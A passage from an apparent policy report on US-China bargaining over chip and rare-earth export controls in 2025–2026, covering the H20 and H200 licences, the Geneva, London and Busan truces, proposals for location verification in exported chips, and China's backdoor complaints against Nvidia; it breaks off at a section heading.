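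Fentanyl producers can also buy precursors from India. US intelligence agencies named China as the primary source of precursors in March 2025, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service (2026) primer, but a year later they named China and India. Some of the trade may have moved, or the agencies may have changed their emphasis.

Little public information is available about enforcement inside China. In 2025 the US State Department called that enforcement "uneven and opaque" and said China had often failed to act against companies selling unlisted chemicals. In December 2025 China's police ministry said the two countries had jointly investigated "multiple cases", but gave no details. Liu recommends judging China by licence refusals, customs seizures, prosecutions and company closures, and finds little public evidence of sustained results on any of them. The DEA closed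 its Shanghai and Guangzhou offices in 2024, which reduced the US presence in China.

Chip features could be easier to monitor than chemical export controls in one respect. American officials cannot see how many export licences China refuses, but they could count signed replies from chips. They would still miss chips that the rule did not cover or that owners never registered, just as chemical controls miss unlisted chemicals, because those chips would send no replies.

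## The Geneva and London truces and the H20 chip, 2025

In the fentanyl exchange, China changed its regulations and the United States offered relief, but in the spring of 2025 the two governments bargained mainly by blocking each other's supplies. China began requiring licences to export rare earths in April, and over the next two months the United States restricted exports of chip-design software, ethane and jet engines. Each then eased its restrictions so that the other would do the same. In July the United States also promised to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market that Washington had restricted in April. American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether they had traded the chip for rare-earth magnets.

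### Tariffs, magnets and the H20 in April

On 2 April 2025 Trump announced new tariffs on most countries, including 34 percent on Chinese goods. China matched that rate, and further rounds over the next ten days raised both countries' tariffs to 125 percent. The separate 20 percent fentanyl tariff brought the American total to 145 percent, the figure in FreightWaves' *White House says China trade deal reached after ‘productive’ talks*. These rates exclude older duties, so they are lower than the Congressional Research Service's averages for that month.

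On 4 April China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Announcement No.18 of 2025*, began requiring export licences for seven of the seventeen rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule also covered samarium-cobalt magnets and the heat-resistant neodymium magnets that contain terbium or dysprosium, but not ordinary neodymium magnets. It took effect the same day and applied to every destination. The ministry cited national security and non-proliferation, but CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* describes the rule as a response to Trump's tariffs.

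On 9 April, the day of the last American tariff increase, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia had designed the chip mainly for Chinese customers and made it less powerful than its best products. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The government said it imposed the requirement because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

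The restriction stopped Nvidia from shipping $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter, after it had sold $4.6 billion worth. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter (NVIDIA, 2025).

### What the Geneva truce covered

Negotiators met in Geneva in May and published their terms on the 12th. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), each government cancelled the tariff increases it had imposed after its first 34 percent, suspended 24 points of that 34 percent for 90 days, and kept the other 10. This left additional tariffs of 30 percent on Chinese goods, including the fentanyl tariff, and 10 percent on American goods. Unless the governments extended the truce, the 24 points would return when the 90 days ended, even if both had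 kept their promises.

China also promised to suspend or remove the "non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken against the United States since 2 April. The joint statement did not list them. China had issued the rare-earth rule in that period but had formally applied it to all countries on security grounds, so it could argue that the rule was not a countermeasure against the United States. The statement also left open whether China had to repeal a licensing rule or only approve applications faster.

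The United States promised only tariff cuts. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), other US measures would remain in place. Chip controls were therefore outside the deal, and the joint statement did not forbid new ones.

### The warning about Ascend chips

On 13 May, a day after the governments published the Geneva terms, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies in a press release that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls.

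The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the legal argument in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). A Chinese company that designs an advanced AI chip has probably used American design software, or had the chip made on machines that depend on American technology. The company would then have needed a US licence to send the design to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to send back the finished chips. The bureau thinks such production likely violated these licence requirements. General Prohibition 10, an existing regulation, forbids anyone to buy, use, store, finance or service a controlled item if they know of a violation connected with it.

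A data centre in Malaysia that installs Ascend chips could therefore break US law without dealing with an American company. In its guidance, the bureau presumes that the prohibition applies to the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and warns of fines, imprisonment and loss of access to American exports. It tells users to confirm with their suppliers that the necessary licences exist. The bureau made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to analyse it, for instance by taking it apart.

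Within days the bureau rewrote its press release. The law firm Akin noted the new version on 16 May in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The bureau had removed the phrase "anywhere in the world" and now described the guidance as alerting industry to the risks of using Chinese chips. The guidance itself still addressed companies "in the United States and abroad", so the legal threat was the same.

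China noticed the change but was not satisfied. On 19 May its commerce ministry said the warning had seriously undermined the consensus reached in Geneva and told the United States to "correct its mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *China accuses US of undermining trade talks with warnings against Huawei chips* (2025). Two days later it threatened that anyone who carried out the American measures, or helped to, might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). Companies now risked American penalties for using Ascend chips and Chinese penalties for giving them up because of the guidance.

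### Slow licences and American retaliation

Magnets remained scarce after Geneva. According to CSIS, Chinese officials delayed export licences, and some American manufacturers began shutting down operations because they had run short of rare earths. On 30 May Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, accused China of "slow rolling" its compliance, according to Fortune (2025). Trump also said China had broken the deal.

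It is hard to tell whether China was stalling. The commerce ministry had 45 working days to decide on an application, so it could lawfully have taken until about 11 June to answer one filed when the rule began. Delays in late May were therefore compatible with normal procedure, although China could have sped up its approvals. Chinese officials did not publicly tie the delays to the Ascend warning.

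The United States responded with export restrictions. On 29 May a Commerce Department letter restricted sales to China by Synopsys (2025), one of the largest makers of software for designing chips and testing the designs. Its main competitors, Cadence and Siemens, faced restrictions too. The department also required licences to export ethane, a gas used to make plastics. It suspended GE Aerospace's licences to ship engines for the C919, a Chinese airliner, and other companies' licences to supply Chinese nuclear plants, according to the Oman Observer's *US lifts curbs for chip design software due to trade war truce*.

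On 2 June the Chinese commerce ministry accused the United States of seriously undermining the Geneva consensus. Xinhua's *U.S. seriously undermines consensus reached during talks in Geneva* (2025) lists three of its complaints: the AI chip guidance, the halt to software sales and the plan to revoke Chinese students' visas. The joint statement covered none of these. China read the truce more broadly, as a commitment by both sides to take no new hostile steps, while the United States relied on its own reading of China's promise about countermeasures.

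In an interview reported by Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Trade Representative*, Greer later said that the American restrictions on ethane, aircraft parts and other goods had helped bring about the next round of talks. The restrictions resemble what Kenneth Oye called blackmail, because they also hurt American sellers. They may have worked, since talks resumed in London on 9 June, less than two weeks after the letter to Synopsys. But American factories were running out of magnets at the same time, so the United States had its own urgent reason to negotiate.

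### The London exchange

Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 5 June, and their negotiators agreed on a framework in London on 9 and 10 June. *China and US confirm agreement on trade framework* (Hubenko, 2025) reports that the governments confirmed the details on 27 June. China would review and approve export applications for controlled goods, and the United States would lift restrictive measures. The governments published short descriptions of this exchange instead of a full text.

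On 2 July the Commerce Department cancelled the restrictions on design software and ethane. In a statement reproduced by Fudan University, the Chinese commerce ministry responded to reports that aircraft engine exports could also resume. It said China was processing applications for eligible goods under its own laws.

The exchange mostly reversed restrictions that were only weeks or months old.

| | March 2025 | Early June 2025 | Late July 2025 |
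|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rare earths and related magnets | No licence under the April rule | Licence required, slow approvals | Licence required, faster approvals |
| Chip-design software | Mostly available | Blocked | Available again |
| Ethane | Available | Licence required | Available again |
| Nvidia H20 | On sale | Blocked | Licences promised |
| US warning on Ascend chips | None | In force | In force |

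Each government kept one new measure. China had promised to approve qualifying applications but not to abolish its licensing system, so it could slow shipments again. The United States kept the Ascend guidance, which Lichtenbaum (2025) was still explaining to companies in late August in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*. China's licensing system was probably more useful in negotiations because it could quickly affect factories that had few other suppliers.

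### Was the H20 traded for rare earths?

American officials at first denied any such trade. On 11 June the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a Senate subcommittee that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths". He cited the H20 restriction as evidence that the administration was doing the opposite, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China’s Critical Minerals* (2025). Greer said the next day that the United States had made no concessions on AI in London. But on 9 June a senior official had said that the United States was willing to lift controls on certain chips in return for critical minerals.

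On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of H20 licences. Bessent now said that the restriction had been a "negotiating chip" in both Geneva and London. Asked again whether there had been a quid pro quo, he called the arrangement "part of a mosaic", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was more direct, telling Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets", in a report carried by Malay Mail (2025). He repeated on 23 July that the United States had offered to remove the H20 controls if China loosened its restrictions on magnets.

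China's commerce ministry disagreed. On 18 July it said that the United States had by early July lifted the restrictions discussed in London, and had since approved H20 exports on its own initiative, according to a translation in Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025).

Both governments had reasons to describe the decision as they did. Bessent and Lutnick were defending a reversal that members of both parties had criticised, which was easier to justify if the United States had received magnets in return. The Chinese ministry had reason to deny owing anything for the chips. It also presented its rare-earth approvals as the ordinary application of Chinese law, which would be less convincing if it had granted them in exchange for H20s.

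The accounts may be partly compatible. American negotiators could have told their Chinese counterparts that H20 sales would resume without making this one of the agreed terms. This is consistent with Lutnick's remarks on CNBC, where he said only that "we told them that we would start to resell them", according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025). But telling them this would still contradict Greer's claim in June that the London talks involved no concessions on AI.

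Magnet shipments help test the link. Chinese customs data show that magnet exports to the United States were about 46 tonnes in May, roughly 93 percent less than a year earlier. They rose to about 353 tonnes in June and 619 tonnes in July, slightly more than in July 2024. Most of the recovery from May to June came before Nvidia's announcement, so the announcement did not cause it. A private promise in London might have contributed, but so might the US promise to resume exports of software and ethane.

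Even in early August, Greer said magnet supplies were only "about halfway there", according to Fortune's *Greer says U.S.-China talks ‘about halfway there’ on rare earths* (2025). The customs data do not necessarily contradict him, because they combine all rare-earth magnets, including the ordinary neodymium ones that needed no licence. A recovery in the total can therefore hide a shortage of the heat-resistant kinds. Buyers may also have been rebuilding their stocks.

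The Trump administration may have had other reasons to allow H20 sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House on 10 July, four days before the announcement. Rhodium Group, a research firm, said Nvidia had gone from being the main target of American chip controls to being the main influence on them. Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, according to a Bloomberg article carried by TechCentral. Bessent argued that Huawei already had an equivalent chip and that the ban only helped it win customers.

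If Huawei's chips were as good as the H20, as Bessent argued, the H20 was an odd thing to trade for magnets, because China would not gain much by getting it back. The argument also conflicts with his description of the H20 in June as "a very upper-end chip". Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that by August he was defending negotiations over H20 controls by saying the chips posed no national security problem. He was responding to criticism of a new arrangement under which the government would take 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales to China.

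The most likely explanation is that the Trump administration treated the H20 as a concession within the wider negotiations, but China never accepted it as part of a specific exchange. A government can enforce an exchange only if both sides agree on what they exchanged. If China slowed its magnet licences again, the United States could ban the H20 again, but it could not point to a promise that China acknowledged making in return for the chip.

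The same uncertainty surrounded the next chip decision. In May 2026 Greer said negotiators had not discussed chip export controls at the Beijing summit. But Reuters reported that the administration had cleared H200 sales to several Chinese companies after Trump met Xi, according to The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing*.

### New controls held back

The truces may also have affected controls that the United States never announced. On 28 July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the government had frozen new restrictions on technology exports to China to avoid disrupting the trade talks and to help Trump secure a meeting with Xi. Eight people, including current and former officials, told the newspaper that the Bureau of Industry and Security had been instructed in recent months to avoid tough moves on China, according to OODA Loop's *Donald Trump freezes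 export controls to secure trade deal with China*.

Reuters could not immediately verify this, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department answered its questions, according to The Star's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal, FT says* (2025). The report is plausible, because five days earlier Lutnick had said that the United States and China would use their next talks, in Stockholm, to discuss where to draw the line on export controls. The talks took place on 28 and 29 July, and the governments extended the tariff truce in August.

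If the report is accurate, this form of hostage risk is easy to miss. When officials quietly decide not to write a rule, the public sees nothing comparable to the Senate halting its consideration of SALT II because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States may therefore have given up more on chips for the truce than the H20, but nobody outside the government can say how much. Even with the freeze, the bureau evidently did not back down completely, since it kept its Ascend guidance in place.

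### Shaping Chinese chips during a truce

The Ascend guidance was the closest the United States came in these months to regulating Chinese AI chips. It only discouraged people from using the chips, under existing rules, and required no changes from Huawei, but China still called it a breach of the truce within a week. Location verification would require much more of Huawei. If the United States demanded it during a truce without negotiating it first, China would probably treat the demand as another breach.

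However, the guidance did not end the truce. China was still objecting to it on 18 July, but in the same statement it confirmed that it was approving controlled exports. Chinese officials evidently wanted the tariff cuts and the return of American software more than they wanted to punish the United States over Ascend. The truce could survive an unwelcome measure on Chinese chips, at least one that China could ignore at home, unlike a requirement to let American servers query chips in its own data centres.

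China's threat against companies that followed the guidance would also make it harder to impose governance features through foreign buyers. If the United States told data centres in Malaysia or the Gulf to buy Ascend chips only with location verification, China could punish buyers who complied, and Huawei would have no reason to add the feature unless its own government allowed it. American pressure might then reduce Huawei's foreign sales without leading it to make chips that outsiders could check.

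The guidance gives the United States something to offer, because the prohibition applies only to chips without the necessary American authorisation. The Commerce Department could offer to authorise Ascend chips with approved governance features, which would make them safer for foreign companies to buy. Huawei would value this more if the guidance has deterred many customers, but that is difficult to measure from outside.

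Such an offer would be politically difficult because Huawei, by applying for American authorisation, would be accepting that US law governs chips designed and made in China, which the Chinese government rejects. The United States could avoid this problem by withdrawing the guidance while China separately adopted its own rule on chip features. In London, China similarly described its side of the exchange as approving applications under Chinese law.

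## China's objections to tracked chips and its limits on buying them

On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia announced that it would get H20 licences, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company over alleged backdoors (hidden means of access) in the chip. The regulator cited a proposal in the US Congress to make exported chips reveal their location. The Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in 2026 it let in only small numbers of the much more powerful H200. If China turns down American chips that the United States is willing to sell, offering access to them may do little to persuade it to accept governance features in Chinese chips.

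### A bill to track exported chips

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025, four days before the Geneva truce. Smugglers were getting restricted Nvidia chips into China, and the Commerce Department had few ways to trace a chip after its first sale. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the department 180 days to require location verification in advanced AI chips before export. Licensed exporters would have to report credible information that a chip had moved, reached a different user or been tampered with. The department could also record where each exported chip was and who was using it.

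Cotton's bill presented tracking partly as a way to loosen export controls. If officials could see where chips went, the United States could sell more of them to more countries. The department would recommend such changes to Congress each year. The bill thus offered a small exchange, wider access to chips in return for tracking features, but the offer was meant for American partners, not China.

The bill also directed the department to study a function for checking what kind of work a chip was doing and another for modifying "the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include slowing them down or disabling them. Chinese officials later raised the danger of remote shutdown, which the bill asked the department to consider but did not require.

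Some Americans also thought the features would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that mandatory location verification would create new weaknesses in systems that depend on the chips, including those of American allies. Representative Bill Huizenga, who sponsored the House version, offered a softer text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
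|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Requirement | Location verification in every covered chip | A reliable way to detect diversion, such as site audits, written confirmations by trusted companies or timed signals |
| Further functions to study | Checks on a chip's work; changes to how illegally acquired chips function | Resistance to tampering; any other suitable way to prevent unauthorised use |
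| Remote shutdown | No mention | No instruction to require it |
| Waiver | None | Possible if the rules unduly burden US competitiveness |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would not fully address a Chinese buyer's worry about remote shutdown. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or a geofence that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. But it does not forbid them either, and it leaves the department's other powers intact.

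The waiver also matters for a deal with China. The department could use it only if, among other conditions, there were so many untracked foreign chips on the market that its other powers could not deal with the problem. Those chips would most likely be Huawei's Ascend chips. A data centre operator in the Gulf that objected to American tracking could buy from Huawei instead, so the United States has a commercial reason as well as security reasons to want similar features in Chinese chips.

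The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The bill had support from both parties, though sources differ on how the committee voted. The sponsor's release, the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*, gives the vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote.

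The push for chip legislation gained momentum in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job over a relationship that raised national security concerns. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the Senate Banking chairman, had not supported the three chip bills before 3 December. His was the last approval they needed to join the defence bill, Faisal reports. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of Brookings said Trump would have to sign almost anything in that bill because he wanted its military spending. An advocate for AI safety laws estimated a chance of up to 65 percent that at least a couple of the measures would pass. None had become law by 5 December.

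### The regulator's complaint

On 31 July 2025, the Chinese regulator said that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems. Its grounds were that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Citing China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, it told Nvidia to explain the risks of the H20 and submit supporting documents.

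Chinese officials present their objection to tracked chips as a matter of protecting users. If a foreign chip in a bank or hospital communicates with servers abroad, a government that treats China as an adversary might learn where the buyer's computers are and how many it has. If the chip also accepts commands, that government might stop it during a crisis. American officials have used much the same reasoning to keep Huawei's equipment out of telephone networks, generally without publishing proof of a backdoor.

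China also has an economic objection. In July 2026, when news emerged that the three chip bills might join the defence bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. Its spokesperson said that arbitrary disruption of supply chains served no one's interest (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Only one of the three bills concerns tracking, while the other two would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking machines, so this statement is weak evidence of how strongly China objects to tracking in particular.

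Nvidia replied within a week. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He compared such features to the Clipper chip, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The US government promoted that encryption chip in the 1990s and planned to keep copies of its keys, but dropped it after researchers found flaws and few people bought it. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) notes that Nvidia was repeating earlier denials. Reber also criticised the American policymakers who wanted remote controls in chips.

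### What the H20 could do

The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20. No American law required one, and Nvidia had a strong reason not to add one secretly, because its discovery would alarm customers everywhere. Still, Nvidia's denial does not prove that the chip has no backdoor. Buyers can test for known weaknesses, but they can hardly rule out a hidden function in a chip with tens of billions of transistors and proprietary firmware.

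Tracking and remote shutdown are separate functions, and the evidence for each differs. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced optional software that can show which country a chip is operating in. Nvidia had already demonstrated the technology in private, according to Wccftech. Reuters reported that it would come first to Blackwell chips, which have better security features for attestation than the previous generation, which includes the H20. If an owner installs the software and stays online, Nvidia can therefore locate a chip without special tracking hardware. This partly supports the regulator's claim about tracking, but it doesn't show that anyone could switch off an H20, or locate one without its owner's help.

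In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. The report made Chinese suspicions easier to understand, although a tracker in a box or server casing is not evidence that the processor has a backdoor.

### From optional software to a condition of sale

Customers using the new software, now called Fleet Intelligence, install a small program on their servers that sends readings to a service run by Nvidia. According to Nvidia, the service uses attestation to check that the chips are running approved firmware. When it announced the software, Nvidia repeated that its chips had no hardware tracking or kill switches. TechSpot pointed out that an optional tool would do little against smuggling, since a smuggler's customers would presumably not install it.

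Within a year, on 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that buy AI chips and rent out computing power) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software can track processors for US government audits, according to Faisal. Nvidia also created a compliance chief post that will report to Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

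Nvidia's location verification tool covered about 100,000 chips, and the company gave no date for the new requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The site cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such methods can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but perhaps not Hong Kong from neighbouring Shenzhen.

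Nvidia's customers know about the software, so it is not a backdoor. But in less than a year the company went from offering it as a convenience to making it a condition of sale, and Chinese officials can cite this as a reason to distrust assurances that a function is voluntary. According to Newsroom America, Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review that he planned a bill that would go further by requiring an advanced chip to have a licence to operate, which would be verified before the chip could connect. That would come close to the remote control that the Chinese regulator warned about.

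### A 15 percent share of H20 sales

While Nvidia was answering China's accusations, it was negotiating the price of its American licences. On 11 August 2025 Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in China. He said he had first asked for 20 percent.

The arrangement had two legal problems. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it did not match their use of the harbours. A percentage of sales is not tied to any government service either. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also bars the Commerce Department from charging a fee for considering a licence application. The administration could argue that the companies paid voluntarily, but a court might have rejected this because they needed the licences.

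Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected to receive the 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it, and that paying might expose the company to lawsuits. The issue became less urgent because Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the three months to late October, a tiny fraction of its sales before the April ban. The government's share would have been about $7.5 million.

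### China tells companies not to buy

Sales were low mainly because the Chinese government had discouraged them. On 12 August 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials had advised companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addicting Chinese developers to American technology had also insulted senior officials and helped turn them against the chip.

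The restrictions soon extended beyond the H20. In September the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia could sell this one without a licence, so neither the revenue share nor the risk of another American ban explains the decision well. In early November Reuters reported that China had recently told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Those less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed.

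### The H200 and its conditions

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, which China had just refused.

The government also changed how it would collect the money. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia would bring them into the United States before sending them to China. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on such chips under Section 232, exempting those that stayed in American data centres. The government could then collect an import tax without calling it a tax on exports. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes this as a pathway that Huang and Trump brokered, which angered those who wanted to deny Chinese developers computing power. Because Trump imposed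 the tariff under Section 232, the Supreme Court's February ruling on emergency tariffs did not affect it.

The Commerce Department published its licence conditions the same week. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips to confirm that they stayed within the performance limits. Nvidia could ship to China no more than half the volume of a product that it sold to American customers, and had to show that American buyers would still have enough supply. Chinese customers needed adequate security procedures and could not use the chips for military purposes. These conditions relied on laboratory tests, sales records and customer checks rather than a feature in the chip that would keep reporting after delivery.

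### Few chips reach the mainland

Reuters reported in mid-January that Chinese customs officers had told shipping agents that Nvidia's H200 chip was not permitted to enter China, and that officials had told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Two weeks later, during a visit by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Reuters reported that China had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand chips, mainly for three internet companies. But shipments remained negligible in July, even though the United States was licensing more Chinese buyers, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

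ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August, with China now granting import licences case by case. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that they had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked enough power to run them. Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*).

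In November both the US government and Nvidia became more restrictive. Chinese companies had been getting computing power by renting chips in data centres abroad, and on the 16th the Commerce Department announced a rule on such rentals. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), an overseas data centre now needs a US licence to supply companies headquartered in China above a level of processing performance equivalent to about 760 H200s. Data centres already above that level have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

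The next day Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China, although the US government had not withdrawn its permission. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, attributed major changes in its market to "national security dynamics", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Huang returned on 23 November, but in early December Nvidia was still not selling the H200 there. It had earned $2.4 billion in China in the previous quarter from less advanced chips, according to Faisal, and told investors to expect no further revenue from the country.

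Nvidia's withdrawal also makes chip access harder to use as a concession. A licence allows Nvidia to sell but does not require it to, so an American negotiator who promised China H200s would need Nvidia to agree. If the AI Overwatch Act passes, Congress will have 30 days to block individual licences for other advanced chips.

### How much China needs American chips

China has a large shortage of computing capacity, which imported H200s would relieve. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, compares a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The Huawei site is one of China's biggest but has only about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than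 Nvidia, and its best chips do less computing per unit of electricity. Two sites are too few to measure the gap between the countries, but the comparison suggests that chips limit China's AI industry more than power does.

Chinese companies have also gone to considerable trouble to use American chips. Some have rented them abroad, on a scale that led the Commerce Department to write a new rule. Others have bought from smugglers, who cannot offer a warranty or reliable servicing. Huang told senators on 3 December that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

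Domestic chips are becoming a better substitute, at least for some work. In December 2026 TechNode reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using Huawei's Ascend 950 chips for a substantial share of the live traffic on its V4.1 Flash model. Training a large new model is usually harder to move to different chips than inference, which is running a finished model to answer users, because training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks without serious errors. DeepSeek's use of Ascend chips shows that they are useful in a commercial service, but not that Huawei can make enough of them or that they can replace Nvidia's for training.

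The Chinese government values American chips less than Chinese AI companies do. ByteDance gains computing power from an H200, but the government also has to consider that each imported chip may take a sale from Huawei, along with revenue and engineering experience that would help Huawei improve. An American concession that Chinese developers want may therefore be worth little to the officials who would have to require governance features in Huawei's Ascend chips.

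### Self-reliance or bargaining

China may have limited its purchases to protect its own chip industry, or to get a better offer from the United States. Some evidence supports the bargaining explanation. Trump offered the H200 after China discouraged purchases of the H20, so Beijing may have thought its refusal had worked. The first H200 deliveries came the month before Trump and Xi met in Washington, and China may have allowed them as a gesture. Refusing the H20 also undermined American claims to have traded it for rare-earth magnets, since China could say it had never wanted the chip.

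But China's handling of the H200 is hard to explain as bargaining, because a buyer holding out for a better offer would normally accept once the offer improved. China instead blocked the chip at customs, took about eight months to admit the first deliveries, and kept most of the licensed chips out of the mainland. Its instruction to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D is also hard to explain as bargaining over licences, because that chip needed no American licence.

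The security complaint fits either explanation. China let ByteDance and Tencent import H200s without publicly settling its questions about backdoors, so it evidently considers the risk acceptable for some users. It could still be sincerely worried about government systems, where it has been strictest, and also use the complaint to justify favouring Huawei.

China's pursuit of self-reliance explains more of its behaviour, with exceptions for companies that need more computing power than Chinese chipmakers can supply. Its requests in the trade talks also fit this goal. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that China wanted the United States to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Huawei needs this memory to make more Ascend chips. Relaxing the controls would probably win larger concessions from China than allowing it to import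 H200s, but it would also help Huawei replace Nvidia and leave the United States with less to withhold if China later switched off the governance features.

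## Rare-earth controls and the Busan truce, from October 2025

Both governments wrote new export rules in the autumn of 2025 despite the summer truce. On 29 September the US Commerce Department extended the Entity List to thousands of subsidiaries through the Affiliates Rule. Ten days later China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. When Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October, they agreed to suspend both measures for a year. Their governments have since extended the suspensions to 10 January 2027.

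### The Affiliates Rule

Under the Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), any company at least half owned by companies on the Entity List automatically faces the same restrictions. The rule adds stakes together, so it covers a firm if one listed company holds 30 percent and another holds 20. Previously, a listed company could set up a legally separate subsidiary abroad and buy American goods through it until the Commerce Department listed the subsidiary too.

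Exporters now had to find out who owned their customers, and the department could penalise them even for an honest mistake. A smaller stake did not trigger the rule but counted as a warning sign that called for further checks. An exporter that was unsure who owned a customer had to settle the question, apply for a licence or find an exemption.

WireScreen (2025), which sells data on Chinese companies, counted more than 20,000 Chinese entities that the rule would newly restrict, compared with about 1,300 China-related names already on the list. People commonly used the figure to describe the rule, as in Caixin's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms Suspended in U.S.-China Deal* (2025). The count includes firms that have closed or lost their registration, so the number of working companies is lower. WireScreen profits when exporters need ownership checks. Kharon, a competitor, had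 estimated before the rule came out that a 50 percent test would reach thousands of subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which wrote the rule, argued that national security required it or a stricter version. The US government suspended the rule after six weeks as part of a trade deal. It had earlier traded away software and ethane restrictions in London, but those were quick retaliation, while this was a general regulation with a long security justification. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that even a rule with such a justification is negotiable.

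### China's rules of 9 October

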